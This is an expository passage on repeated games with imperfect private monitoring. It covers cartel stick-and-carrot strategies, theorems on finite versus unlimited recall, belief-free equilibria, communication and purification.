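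### A stick and a carrot

Cartel members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each would like to produce more in secret, and because demand is random, a low price doesn't prove that anyone has cheated. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, studied firms that all see the same price. They found optimal symmetric equilibria that need only two output levels and two sets of prices.

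Phelan and Skrzypacz describe such an equilibrium as an automaton with two states. In R, for reward, the firms produce less than they would in a one-round equilibrium. In P, for punishment, they produce more. They generally stay in R if the price is high enough, and generally return from P to R if the price is low enough, since a low price during a punishment is evidence that the firms did produce more. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot strategy, because the firms dislike the punishment but carry it out to get back to R.

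In a small version, two firms each produce one or two units. The price is high with probability 0.9 if both produce one unit, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both produce two. A firm earns 1.1 per unit at the high price and 0.1 at the low price, which gives these expected profits.

| | Rival produces one unit | Rival produces two units |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm produces one unit** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Firm produces two units** | 1.2 | 0.4 |

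Each firm produces one unit in state R and two in state P. A low price switches the state, and a high price leaves it unchanged. The discount factor is 0.95.

If both firms see the same price, this is a strict equilibrium. A firm gains 0.2 at once by producing an extra unit in R or holding back a unit in P. Either deviation lowers the chance of being in R next round by 0.4. Being in R rather than P is worth 0.6, because the two states differ only in the current round's profit (1.0 or 0.4) and lead back to R with the same probability. Deviating then costs the firm 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.228 in later profit, more than the 0.2 it gains. Each firm earns 0.943 per round on average, compared with 0.8 in the symmetric one-round equilibrium.

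The strategy has only two states but an unlimited memory. The current state depends on whether the number of low prices since the start is even or odd, so a low price in round one still affects output in round 1,000.

### Each firm sees its own price

Now suppose that each firm misreads the price with probability 0.01, independently of the other, and that its profit depends on the price it sees. Exactly one firm misreads the price in about 2 per cent of rounds. When this happens, the firms end up in different states, and only another such round can return them to the same state. In the long run, they are in different states half the time.

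A firm can't see its rival's state, but it can learn something about it from its own prices. The table shows the probability the firm assigns to its rival being in R if both were known to start there.

| High prices since round one | Saw a high price in round one, produces one unit | Saw a low price in round one, then produces two units | Saw a low price in round one, then produces one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
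| 0 | 0.989 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.375 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.919 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.691 |
| Limit | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

The middle column describes a firm that follows the strategy. After seeing a low price, it moves to P and begins to produce two units. At first it is fairly sure that its rival has done the same. But it keeps seeing high prices, which have probability 0.5 if the rival is producing one unit and only 0.108 if the rival is producing two. The firm soon concludes that its rival never moved to P.

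In P, producing one unit for a round instead of two raises a firm's payoff by 0.015 if the rival is in R and lowers it by 0.031 if the rival is in P. The firm therefore prefers one unit once it assigns a probability above 0.664 to the rival being in R. This happens after two high prices, but the strategy requires the firm to keep producing two. Since this history can arise without any deviation, the stick-and-carrot strategy isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

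Observing prices more accurately only delays the failure. The failure takes three high prices in a row instead of two if the firms misread one price in a thousand, and eight if they misread one in a million.

### Almost-public monitoring

Mailath and Morris ask which equilibria of a game with public signals survive when the signals become slightly private. To state what "slightly" means, they give each player a function that translates every private signal either into one of the public signals or into a blank, for signals that she can't interpret. Several private signals may translate into the same public one. Write $\rho(y\mid a)$ for the probability of the public signal $y$ after the actions $a$. The private monitoring is $\varepsilon$-close to the public monitoring if, for every $a$ and $y$,

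$$\big|\Pr(\text{all players' signals translate into }y\mid a)-\rho(y\mid a)\big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

and if a player whose own signal $\omega_i$ translates into $y$ is nearly sure that everyone else's does too:

$$\Pr(\text{all other players' signals translate into }y\mid a,\omega_i)\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

The cartel's second condition is harder to meet. When both firms have produced one unit, a firm that sees a low price believes with probability 0.908 that its rival saw a low price too, so a misreading probability of 0.01 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.092.

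The translation also turns any public strategy into a private one, as long as no signal is a blank. Each player runs the public automaton on her own translated signals, as the firms did above.

### Short memory survives

Their positive result, Theorem 1, is that the translated strategies of a strict perfect public equilibrium with finite recall form a Nash equilibrium if the private monitoring is close enough to the public monitoring. Each player's action depends only on the last L signals, so older disagreements do not matter. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a player is nearly certain that the others' last L signals translate into the same list as hers, and hence that they are in the same state. Because the equilibrium is strict, each action was better than the alternatives by some margin, which is enough to outweigh a small remaining doubt.

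Blanks complicate the result only slightly. Mailath and Morris first fix an arbitrary behavior for each player whenever one of that player's last L signals was a blank. The other players think this unlikely, so it doesn't affect their incentives when their own last L signals contain no blanks. The players can then choose their best actions after blanks. The resulting equilibrium matches the public one whenever the recent signals are interpretable, and it gives nearly the same payoffs.

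The theorem depends on the condition about a player's beliefs after each signal. Sugaya and Takahashi (2010), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, drop that condition and require only that signals match with high probability overall, and they show that even a one-round punishment can then fail. In their example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma observe an underlying number with small errors, and each treats a reading of zero or more as good and a negative reading as bad. They nearly always agree, but a player whose reading is just below zero thinks her partner's reading is about equally likely to be above or below zero.

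When she thinks her partner is equally likely to follow either plan, she picks the safer one. If that is cooperation, she cooperates even after readings slightly below zero. Her partner can foresee this, so he cooperates after slightly lower readings still, and the cutoff keeps falling. If defection is safer, the cutoff keeps rising instead. No cutoff near zero works in either case. Sugaya and Takahashi prove that, with two players and two public signals, this kind of unraveling affects nearly every strict equilibrium except repetitions of one-round equilibria.

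Sugaya and Takahashi point out that the proof doesn't extend easily to players who may treat borderline readings as blanks, because the unraveling might then stop. Finite recall thus protects an equilibrium against disagreements that are unlikely after every signal, but not necessarily against those that are only rare on average.

### Long memory fails

Theorem 3 of Mailath and Morris is a partial converse. It covers strict public equilibria with finitely many states and strategies they call separating. A strategy is separating if some infinite sequence of signals keeps different states apart and makes every player act differently in them infinitely often. The cartel's strategy is separating because a run of high prices keeps R at R and P at P, and output always differs between the two. If the private signals are rich and close enough to public, the translated strategies of such an equilibrium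 are not a Nash equilibrium.

Richness ensures that a player's signals can push her beliefs in any direction. For every combination of actions and every public signal, she must have private signals that translate into that public signal and that, alone or in some mixture, favor that combination over any in which her opponents acted differently. Only one player needs such signals. The players' translated signals must also be able to disagree in every possible way.

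The proof generalizes the story of the firm in P. Choose a player who is in one state and gives some small probability to all the others being in another. Then choose a sequence of private signals that returns her and the others to their current states while raising that probability. Repeat the sequence until she is nearly certain that they are in the other state. Because the public equilibrium was strict, her best action is now the one that state prescribes, but her own state prescribes a different one.

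To stay confident about how the others' states change over a long sequence, the player needs very accurate signals. But the more accurate her signals are, the less likely she thinks the others are to be in a different state at the start, so the longer the sequence has to be. Mailath and Morris avoid this circularity by repeating a sequence of fixed length. Each repetition shrinks the odds against the other state by at least a fixed proportion, however large they were at the start. In the cartel example, the sequence is a single high price. When errors are rare and the odds that the rival is in R are not yet high, each high price multiplies those odds by nearly five, so eight high prices can overcome an error probability of one in a million.

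The small cartel doesn't meet the richness condition, because each firm has only one signal that translates into a high price, and that signal can't favor both possible outputs of the rival. The strategy still fails because a high price happens to be evidence for the wrong state. In grim trigger with $q<r$, the evidence instead reassured a punishing player until Mailath and Morris split the good signal in two. Under the richness condition, the failure doesn't depend on which state a particular signal happens to favor.

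Not every strategy with unlimited memory is separating. Mailath and Morris give an example in which two players choose among A, B and C. They get 3 each if both choose A or both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and nothing if their choices differ. There are two public signals, and the strategy has two states that prescribe A. The players alternate between these states as long as they see the first signal. The second signal leads to B from one state and to C from the other. The two states stay distinct for as long as the first signal continues, but the players choose A in both.

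With private signals, the players gradually lose track of which A-state the other is in, until each thinks the two states are equally likely. When the other signal finally comes, B is then better than C whichever state a player is in, because its average payoff is 3 rather than 2. The strategy therefore fails too, for a reason that Theorem 3 doesn't cover. Mailath and Morris know of no strategy with finitely many states and unlimited recall that falls outside the theorem and remains an equilibrium when signals are private, but they haven't ruled one out.

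They concluded that changing a separating strategy only after the rare histories that cause problems doesn't seem to fix it, because each change appears to require further changes until little of the original strategy remains. However, their theorem concerns given strategies and doesn't rule out reaching the players' payoffs by other means.

### Any private signals

Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that an automaton with unlimited recall can't be part of a uniformly strict equilibrium if the players keep moving among all combinations of states. The players' signals may be strongly correlated, independent or anything else, as long as they have full support. Mailath and Morris start from an equilibrium with public signals and perturb it, but Phelan and Skrzypacz's result also covers strategies that don't form an equilibrium under any public monitoring.

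Their proof begins with the fact that an automaton with D states either forgets its starting state within D − 1 rounds or has unlimited recall. The first section explained this for two states. A larger automaton with finite recall must have two states that every observation merges at once, since otherwise some sequence of observations could keep two starting states apart forever. Treating those two states as one gives a smaller automaton that also has finite recall, and the original needs at most one more round to forget its starting state. Each additional state therefore adds at most one round. Mailath and Morris had a looser bound of D(D − 1).

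If recall is unlimited, there are two states that some infinite string of observations never brings to the same state. Each observation includes the player's own action and her signal. With D states, there are only D(D − 1) ordered pairs of different states, so some pair must recur along the string. The observations between two appearances of that pair form a finite string that takes each of its states back to itself. In the cartel, "produce one unit and see a high price" is such a string.

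If a player repeats this string from either state, starting with the same belief about her opponents, her beliefs in every later round are the same in both cases, because Bayes' rule uses what she did and saw, not her own state. These beliefs may not converge, but they must keep returning close to some point, and that point belongs to the long-run belief sets of both states. In the first and last columns of the cartel's table, two firms repeat the same string from different states. They even start with different beliefs, 0.989 and 0.092, and both end up at 0.975.

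A player might not hold the same belief in both states when the string begins. Phelan and Skrzypacz therefore require that, for some number of rounds $t$, play can go from any combination of the players' states to any other in exactly $t$ rounds without anyone deviating. Under this condition, the long-run belief sets don't depend on how the game started, so if they overlap for one starting point, they overlap for all.

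Overlapping belief sets rule out uniform strictness. Suppose states $\omega^1$ and $\omega^2$ prescribe different actions, and a belief $m$ belongs to both of their belief sets, $M(\omega^1)$ and $M(\omega^2)$. In equilibrium, each state's action must be at least as good as the other's at every belief in that state's set. Both conditions hold at $m$, so the player is indifferent between the two actions there. Her gain from choosing the action for $\omega^1$ over the action for $\omega^2$ is linear in her belief and never negative in $M(\omega^1)$. Since it is zero at $m$, it must also be zero at some corner of $M(\omega^1)$. Some histories bring her belief arbitrarily close to that corner, so her gain can't stay above a fixed positive amount after every history, as uniform strictness requires.

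If the two states prescribe the same action now, they must prescribe different actions after some later sequence of observations, or they would be the same state. The player's belief after that sequence is the same from either state, so the argument applies at that point.

The theorem covers the cartel of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. The set of prices that keeps the firms in R differs from the set that returns them from P, so some price belongs to only one of the sets. That price either keeps both states unchanged or swaps them. Because it never merges them, the strategy has unlimited recall. With full support, the firms can also get from any combination of states to any other. The strategy is therefore not a uniformly strict equilibrium under any private price signals with full support, however similar the signals are across firms, even if a device draws the firms' starting states.

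### Two theorems compared

| | Mailath and Morris | Phelan and Skrzypacz |
|---|---|---|
| Private signals | Almost public, and rich for at least one player | Any with full support |
| Strategies | Finitely many states, strict equilibrium with public signals, separating | Finitely many states, unlimited recall, all combinations of states reachable from each other |
| Conclusion | Not a Nash equilibrium | Not a uniformly strict sequential equilibrium |

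Mailath and Morris assume much more about the signals but reach a stronger conclusion. They show that certain strategies aren't Nash equilibria, which means some player has a reason to deviate in the ordinary course of play. A strategy that only fails to be uniformly strict may still be an equilibrium, though after some histories a player has almost no reason to follow it.

Neither theorem covers every case alone. Players who use grim trigger never return from P to R, so the condition on combinations of states fails, but the belief sets still overlap and the last part of the proof applies. Phelan and Skrzypacz's theorem also does not guarantee that finite-recall strategies work. Tit-for-tat, which has one-round recall, failed in the partnership game with its original payoffs at every discount factor.

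### Strategies that escape

Phelan and Skrzypacz use an example to show why their condition on combinations of states matters. Two players choose between ballet and hockey. Each has a high probability of a good outcome if they choose the same event and a low probability if they don't. Unlike in the earlier ballet and hockey game, the players ignore outcomes and alternate each round between going to the ballet together and going to hockey together.

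Like the odd-even plan in the first section, this strategy has unlimited recall under Phelan and Skrzypacz's definition but not under Mailath and Morris's. It is nevertheless uniformly strict. The players are always in the same state, so neither learns anything about the other's state from an outcome. Each is certain which state the other will be in and wants to be in the same one.

The small cartel could do the same. If one firm produces two units and the other produces one, neither wants to change its output. The firms can take turns being the larger producer, whatever prices they see. Each then averages about 0.9, not far below the 0.943 of the stick-and-carrot strategy with public prices. Private noise never gives either firm a reason to doubt what the other will do. This works because the one-round game has two strict equilibria, each favoring a different firm, which many cartels won't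 have.

The result also does not cover strategies with infinitely many states, because the proof requires a pair of states to recur, and an automaton with infinitely many states may never return to the same pair. Bhaskar and Obara's threshold strategy has infinitely many states because its state is the player's exact belief.

The remaining way to avoid the problem is indifference. If a player is indifferent among the actions that different states prescribe, it doesn't matter that she holds the same belief in those states. Phelan and Skrzypacz suggest that this is why folk theorems for private monitoring rely on either indifference or finite recall.

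### What finite recall can achieve

Finite recall may be very restrictive. In the small cartel, it rules out the stick and the carrot even with public prices, if both firms must always act alike. The section on public signals used the same argument to show that cooperation collapses. If two records differ only in the oldest price, a new high price must be worth the same amount after either one. A high price must be worth at least 0.5 more than a low price for both firms to produce one unit, and at least 0.5 less for both to produce two. No finite-recall rule can therefore switch between the two outputs, and the firms are left with the one-round payoff of 0.8.

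Mailath and Morris left open how much finite recall restricts payoffs in general. They also retracted the claim in their 2002 paper that a folk theorem for almost-public monitoring could be proved using finite-recall strategies, because the strategies they had used did not have finite recall.

*Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* proves such a theorem for three or more players when monitoring is also almost perfect. In this setting, each player gets a private report of everyone's actions that is nearly always right and nearly always matches the other players' reports. Patient players can then approximate any feasible payoffs above the minmax as closely as desired in a sequential equilibrium with finite recall. The proof shows that the strategies with announcement rounds, which work under perfect monitoring, still work under both kinds of noise. It requires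 that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax isn't too thin.

This result is stronger than a statement about payoffs because the same strategies work for all sufficiently accurate private signals. The players therefore don't need to know the exact probabilities of error, which they would need for Hörner and Olszewski's finite-recall strategies.

The required accuracy also doesn't increase with patience. As the discount factor rises towards 1, a single round matters less to a player's total payoff, so a strict incentive measured in total payoff may shrink to zero. In Mailath and Olszewski's strategies, the essentially strict incentives described earlier have at least a fixed size, measured in units of a single round's payoff. Without this property, more patient players would need more accurate signals, and one would have to choose the accuracy after the discount factor.

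The theorem doesn't help players whose signals are noisy but nearly identical, like the firms that see almost the same random price. The shared record is valuable to these players because each signal reveals little about what the others did.

### Restoring a shared record

If players can talk after each round, they can turn their private signals into a public record. Mailath and Morris exclude communication and see their results as a sign that it is important.

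McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, study games in which the players act, see their private signals and then simultaneously send public messages. A public strategy depends only on past messages. Since everyone has seen these messages, everyone knows which state the others are in, and one can again analyze the game round by round as if the signals were public. A strategy may have unlimited recall, because players no longer have to guess whether the others remember the same events.

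Players need a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the two firms announce the prices they saw and base the next state on the announcements. A firm in R that saw a low price would like to report a high one to avoid the punishment. But it believes with probability 0.908 that its rival also saw a low price, in which case the reports will conflict. Lying is therefore risky if conflicting reports bring a harsher punishment than the ordinary one. With these numbers, a firm that has produced what it should strictly prefers to tell the truth if the extra penalty is more than about 11 per cent of the difference in value between R and P. Honest firms also incur this penalty when one of them misreads the price, which happens in about 2 per cent of rounds.

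An alternative is to make each player's future payoff independent of her own message, which leaves her indifferent between lying and telling the truth. McLean and colleagues credit Kandori and Matsushima with a folk theorem based on this idea, and set out to replace this indifference with strict incentives.

Let $w_i(m)$ be player $i$'s payoff from the next round onward after the messages $m$. Their equilibria require that, after every public record, if the players should take actions $a$ and report according to $r$, then

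$$u_i(a)+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,E\big[w_i(m)\mid a,r\big]-\eta\;\ge\;u_i(a_i',a_{-i})+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,E\big[w_i(m)\mid (a_i',r_i'),(a_{-i},r_{-i})\big]$$

for every other action $a_i'$ and way of reporting $r_i'$. Here $a_{-i}$ and $r_{-i}$ are the other players' actions and reports, and $\eta$ is a fixed positive amount. The only exceptions are changes in a message that affect nobody's future payoff. A deviation therefore costs at least $\eta$, in units of one round's payoff, however long the game has lasted.

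They prove a folk theorem for these equilibria. Sufficiently patient players can approximate all feasible payoffs above the minmax under conditions on the signals and on the one-round game. The messages must statistically reveal any deviation that doesn't already lower the player's payoff by at least $\eta$ in the current round. With the same exception, they must also help to distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Each player must also have a strict incentive, within the round, to play her part in the action profile that gives her the highest payoff and in one that holds her to her minmax. This last condition is unavoidable because the equilibria are strict. At her minmax, for example, future rewards can't provide the incentive, because they would lift her payoff above it.

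The incentives can't be made much stronger. Losing $\eta$ once has little effect on a very patient player's average payoff, and McLean and colleagues show that when players are patient enough, no equilibrium makes a deviation as bad as losing a fixed amount in every future round. A threat that large would require the continuation payoff to fall well below the current payoff after some message, then well below that after the next such message, and so on until it was below the lowest possible payoff.

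The earlier paper *Robustness of public equilibria in repeated games with private monitoring* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2014) studies whether equilibria that work with public signals survive when signals are private. It calls private monitoring close to public monitoring if some public device can combine the players' private signals into a public signal with nearly the same distribution as the original one. It gives a sufficient condition for uniformly strict public equilibria to survive in such games. With this device, survival depends on how well the combined signals reproduce the public one, and the length of the strategy's memory is no longer the obstacle.

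More shared information doesn't always help a cartel, because firms can use what they learn about each other to find more profitable ways to cheat. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that several recent cartels worked to keep their members' actions and results private, and show that firms can sometimes sustain higher profits with this privacy. Their conditions for this result apply to cartels that divide the market into segments.

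## One-round strategies that keep players indifferent

Overlapping belief sets cause strict strategies with long memory to fail, but they are not a problem if players are indifferent. Piccione (2002) constructed an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma based on indifference, and Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed one that needs only two states. Each player responds to signals just strongly enough that the other gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting, whatever either has seen.

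### Solving for indifference

In an example prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.36 and the cooperator gets −0.54. Each player sees a signal of the other's action, good for cooperation and bad for defection, and the signal is wrong with probability 0.05. The discount factor is 0.8.

In *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016) describe the strategy as a variant of tit-for-tat. Player 2 cooperates in state R and defects in state P. After a bad signal in R, he moves to P with probability $r$. After a good signal in P, he moves back to R with probability $f$. Otherwise he stays in his current state.

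Let $V_R$ and $V_P$ be player 1's payoffs for the rest of the game when player 2 is in R and in P. Write $g=0.36$ for the gain from defecting on a cooperator, $l=0.54$ for the loss from cooperating with a defector, and $e=0.05$ for the error probability. Player 1 is indifferent in both cases if

$$\begin{aligned}
V_R&=(1-\beta)+\beta\,[V_R-e\,r\,(V_R-V_P)] &&\text{(she cooperates)}\\
V_R&=(1-\beta)(1+g)+\beta\,[V_R-(1-e)\,r\,(V_R-V_P)] &&\text{(she defects)}\\
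V_P&=-(1-\beta)\,l+\beta\,[V_P+(1-e)\,f\,(V_R-V_P)] &&\text{(she cooperates)}\\
V_P&=\beta\,[V_P+e\,f\,(V_R-V_P)] &&\text{(she defects)}
\end{aligned}$$

Four equations determine four unknowns. The payoffs are

$$V_R=1-\frac{e\,g}{1-2e}=0.98,\qquad V_P=\frac{e\,l}{1-2e}=0.03,$$

and the probabilities that produce them are

$$r=\frac{(1-\beta)\,g}{\beta(1-2e)(V_R-V_P)}=0.105,\qquad f=\frac{(1-\beta)\,l}{\beta(1-2e)(V_R-V_P)}=0.158 .$$

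Player 2 therefore punishes after about one bad signal in ten and forgives after about one good signal in six. The table splits player 1's payoff into what she earns now and what she earns later, both on the same scale as her payoff for the whole game.

| Player 2 is about to | Player 1 | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 0.200 | 0.780 | 0.980 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 0.272 | 0.708 | 0.980 |
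| Defect | Cooperates | −0.108 | 0.138 | 0.030 |
| Defect | Defects | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

If player 1 believes that player 2 is in R with probability $m$, she expects $0.98m+0.03(1-m)$ whichever action she takes. The same holds in every later round, so she earns the same against him with any strategy, however much of the history it uses. If she also uses his strategy, each player's plan is optimal after every private history and at every belief, which is more than sequential equilibrium requires.

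The strategy needs only one round of memory, because a player's last action, her last signal and a random draw determine what she does next. The one-round version of grim trigger with public reports failed because a player who had made a mistake couldn't tell whether her partner was still cooperating. A player who is kept indifferent still can't tell, but both actions are optimal for her whether or not her partner is cooperating.

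The equations include the probability of player 2's signal given player 1's action but don't involve player 1's own signal, so the correlation between the two signals is irrelevant. Because responses are random, the strategy also doesn't require the exact payoffs that tit-for-tat needs when signals are independent. Since $f/r=l/g$, a player who always responds ($r=f=1$) can keep her partner indifferent only if $g=l$, and then only at one discount factor.

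With these payoffs and errors, the construction works at any discount factor above about 0.387, where $f$ reaches 1. A higher discount factor lowers $r$ and $f$ but leaves the payoff at 0.98. Errors account for the missing 0.02. To offset the temptation to defect, a bad signal must reduce player 1's payoff by an average of 0.4, in units of one round's payoff, and 5 per cent of signals are bad even when she cooperates. According to Iwasaki and colleagues, no other belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma has a higher average payoff.

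### The limits of belief-free payoffs

Ely and colleagues generalized the idea. A pair of strategies is belief-free if, after every pair of private histories, each player's plan for the rest of the game is a best reply to the other's actual plan. Neither player would want to change plans even after secretly learning the other's history.

In such an equilibrium, the set of actions that are optimal for a player in a given round can't depend on what has happened. Ely and colleagues call the two players' sets a regime. In the example, both actions are always optimal for both players, but a public random draw or a fixed cycle can also move players between regimes. Each player's payoff depends only on the other player's state, so the possible payoffs within a fixed sequence of regimes form a rectangle. In the example, if the starting states are random, each player can get any payoff from 0.03 to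 0.98, whatever the other gets.

When monitoring is almost perfect and players are very patient, the sides of the rectangle are easy to compute. If a regime allows player 1 the actions $A_1$ and player 2 the actions $A_2$, her highest and lowest payoffs are close to

$$\bar M_1=\max_{\alpha_2}\,\min_{a_1\in A_1}u_1(a_1,\alpha_2),\qquad \bar m_1=\min_{\alpha_2}\,\max_{a_1}u_1(a_1,\alpha_2),$$

where $\alpha_2$ is any mixture of the actions in $A_2$, and the second maximum covers all of player 1's actions. The first formula contains a minimum because player 2 can use only fines when he is giving her as much as possible. To make her indifferent, he has to bring every action in $A_1$ down to the worst of them.

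The prisoner's dilemma suits this method unusually well because, whatever a player does, she gets at least 1 if her partner cooperates and at most 0 if her partner defects. By having players switch between regimes, Ely and colleagues obtain every feasible payoff pair above what the players can guarantee themselves, so the folk theorem holds as noise vanishes.

It fails in most other games they examine. In their stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if neither does. If only one hunts it, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. When her partner hunts the stag, a player earns 4 by hunting it too and 3 by not, so fines that make her indifferent must reduce the 4 to 3. The players can still get 4 each by hunting the stag in every round regardless of history. But the payoff pair (2, 3.5), which a folk theorem would include, is unattainable. In another of their games,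 the only belief-free payoff is the one-round equilibrium payoff of 0.2 each, although the players could average 0.5 each by alternating between two outcomes.

The partnership game is a prisoner's dilemma, but its signals are too noisy for the method. Suppose player 2 is in the punishment state, P. To make player 1 willing to cooperate, a good signal must be worth about 4.5 rounds' payoff to her, because cooperating lowers her current payoff by 0.642 and raises the chance of a good signal by only 0.1425. She would collect that reward 31 per cent of the time even if she defected, so her payoff in the punishment state would be 1.83, compared with 0.514 in the reward state. Player 2 can reduce her punishment payoff by cooperating and adding smaller rewards, but she still gets at least 0.732. Checking the possible regimes against the conditions of Ely and colleagues shows that permanent defection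 is the only belief-free outcome, however patient the players are. The threshold strategy based on grim trigger sustains cooperation in the same game because it uses beliefs.

Ely and colleagues prove that more accurate signals never shrink the set of payoffs that very patient players can reach in belief-free equilibria. This is an advantage over grim trigger, which stopped being an equilibrium in the partnership game when the probability of misreading fell from 0.025 to 0.01.

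### Folk theorems with longer memory

If single signals are too noisy, players can collect many before responding. Matsushima developed this approach for the prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals. A player stays in one state for a review phase of $T$ rounds and can change state only at the end. Suppose signals are wrong 30 per cent of the time and a review lasts 100 rounds. A partner who always cooperates produces about 30 bad signals, while one who always defects produces about 70, so the count almost always distinguishes the two.

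The difficult case is a partner who defects only a few times. One extra bad signal matters only if it carries the count past the limit, so the limit has to be close enough to 30 to make that a real risk. Ely and colleagues explain how Matsushima chose it. The chance that one more bad signal is decisive falls no faster than $1/T$, while the stake can grow in proportion to $T$. Their product, the expected loss from a single defection, therefore need not shrink to zero in a long review. With the right limit, the most profitable deviation is to defect in all $T$ rounds, which can be detected from the count.

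Independent signals keep a player from learning how her review is going. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* points out that correlated signals would give her clues about whether she is likely to pass, and so about how much her remaining actions matter. If she expected to fail anyway, she would have no reason to go on cooperating.

In *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (2006), Hörner and Olszewski go beyond the prisoner's dilemma to cover any finite number of players and all finite games in which the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax has full dimension. They need signals that are almost always right, but no communication or public random draw. They divide the game into long blocks. At the start of each block, a player is indifferent between several plans, whatever the others have seen, but within the block she may have strict preferences that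 depend on her beliefs. This lets the players coordinate on outcomes they couldn't reach if they had to be indifferent in every round.

Sugaya dropped the requirement that signals be accurate. His theorem holds for almost all signal distributions, provided each player has enough different signals, and his strategies use review phases even when signals are correlated. These results establish what patient players can achieve in principle, but they are less convincing as descriptions of behavior. Iwasaki and colleagues call the strategies behind the general folk theorem "excessively complicated" and note that players must be almost completely patient.

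Iwasaki and colleagues show that players can sometimes pool evidence while remembering only one round. Two firms that meet in many markets receive many signals in each round. In their strategy, a firm's response depends on the pattern of bad signals across markets, including whether every market in one group looks bad. This rarely happens when the rival cooperates everywhere, so the firms lose less to mistaken punishments. With enough markets, each firm earns more per market than it would by playing the two-state strategy separately in each.

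### Small changes in payoffs

In all these equilibria, players must choose between equally good actions in a particular way. In the example, a player should defect with probability 0.105 after a bad signal and never after a good one, although she is indifferent in both cases. Mailath and Morris called this kind of mixing implausible.

Harsanyi gave the usual defense of mixing, which is that it reflects small private variations in payoffs. Game theorists say that a mixed equilibrium can be purified if behavior in the game with such variations approaches that equilibrium as the variations shrink.

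Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested whether Ely and Välimäki's one-round strategies survive small random shocks to payoffs. They gave each player an independent shock in every round and assumed that players see each other's actions perfectly, to isolate the effect of the shocks. For almost all distributions of the shocks, the original equilibrium is not the limit of equilibria in one-round strategies as the shocks become small.

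A likely reason is that there are more conditions to meet than numbers to adjust. With one round of memory, the record can be CC, CD, DC or DD. After any of these, player 1's gain from cooperating is $a+b\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that player 2 cooperates now. Both $a$ and $b$ are the same after all four records, because the future depends only on the current actions. Player 1 cooperates when this gain outweighs her shock, so the distribution of shocks turns each gain into a probability of cooperating. These four probabilities must match the ones that keep player 2 indifferent, but only $a$ and $b$ can be adjusted.

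Longer memory adds the missing flexibility by letting future play depend on older rounds as well as the current actions. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, Second Version*, report that with infinite memory, any equilibrium in which players always give both actions positive probability can be purified. So, at least under perfect monitoring, equilibria that rely on indifference can be purified, but not with one-round memory. This matters for any claim that finite recall is enough for cooperation, because the strategies are simple only if payoffs are exactly the same in every round.

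### Private information that affects nothing

*(Ab)using Indifference* (Barton, 2026) traces the problem to the more general principle that people don't base their choices on private information irrelevant to their own preferences. A player's signal is irrelevant if it changes neither her payoffs nor her beliefs about what others will do.

Strategies can keep players indifferent without any randomizing. In one public goods game, two players each contribute up to one unit per round, and each unit contributed is worth 0.8 to each of them. The discount factor is 0.9. If a player holds back one unit, she gains 0.2 that round. Her partner responds by contributing 0.278 less next round, which lowers her discounted payoff by $0.9\times0.8\times0.278=0.2$. She is therefore indifferent between all contributions, and willing to reduce her own in proportion to any shortfall in his.

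The value of the public good to her may also vary slightly from round to round, in a way only she can see. If it is 0.81, holding back a unit saves her only 0.19, so she contributes everything. If it is 0.79, she contributes nothing. Either way, her choice does not depend on what her partner did last round, so he has no reason to contribute.

Barton proves that this happens whenever private variation in payoffs has a probability density. The proof uses the best payoff a player can get, as a function of her preferences. This function is convex, so it has a single slope almost everywhere. It would have more than one slope wherever she had two different best choices. Ties therefore have probability zero, and a signal that matters only for breaking ties can't influence play.

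In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's optimal actions don't depend on the signals, so signals can only affect which of those actions the player chooses. With private variation in payoffs, players in any such equilibrium must play a one-round equilibrium in every round. This result also applies to equilibria that are belief-free only at the start of each block, but it restricts only the first round of those blocks.

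Barton notes that strategies close to Ely and Välimäki's may still form an equilibrium when payoffs vary, but players would then care about each other's beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a bad signal carries information because player 2 sometimes defects and a defector is likely to defect again. A player with slightly varying payoffs could therefore have a strict reason to respond to it, but that reason would depend on her belief about his state, which depends on her whole history. This is consistent with the finding that the mixed equilibria survive when players have infinite memory. The theorem also doesn't cover signals that are correlated or that directly affect payoffs.

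### One strategy for all patient players

The probabilities 0.105 and 0.158 are correct only for a discount factor of exactly 0.8. If player 2 keeps these probabilities but player 1's discount factor is 0.81, she strictly prefers to cooperate whichever state he is in, so she never wants to punish him. If her discount factor is 0.79, she strictly prefers to defect in both of his states.

Cavounidis and colleagues address this sensitivity with Blackwell equilibrium, which requires a single pair of strategies to remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. They motivate it by uncertainty about how long a relationship will last or what interest rates will be. A firm or a government may also consist of people who differ in patience.

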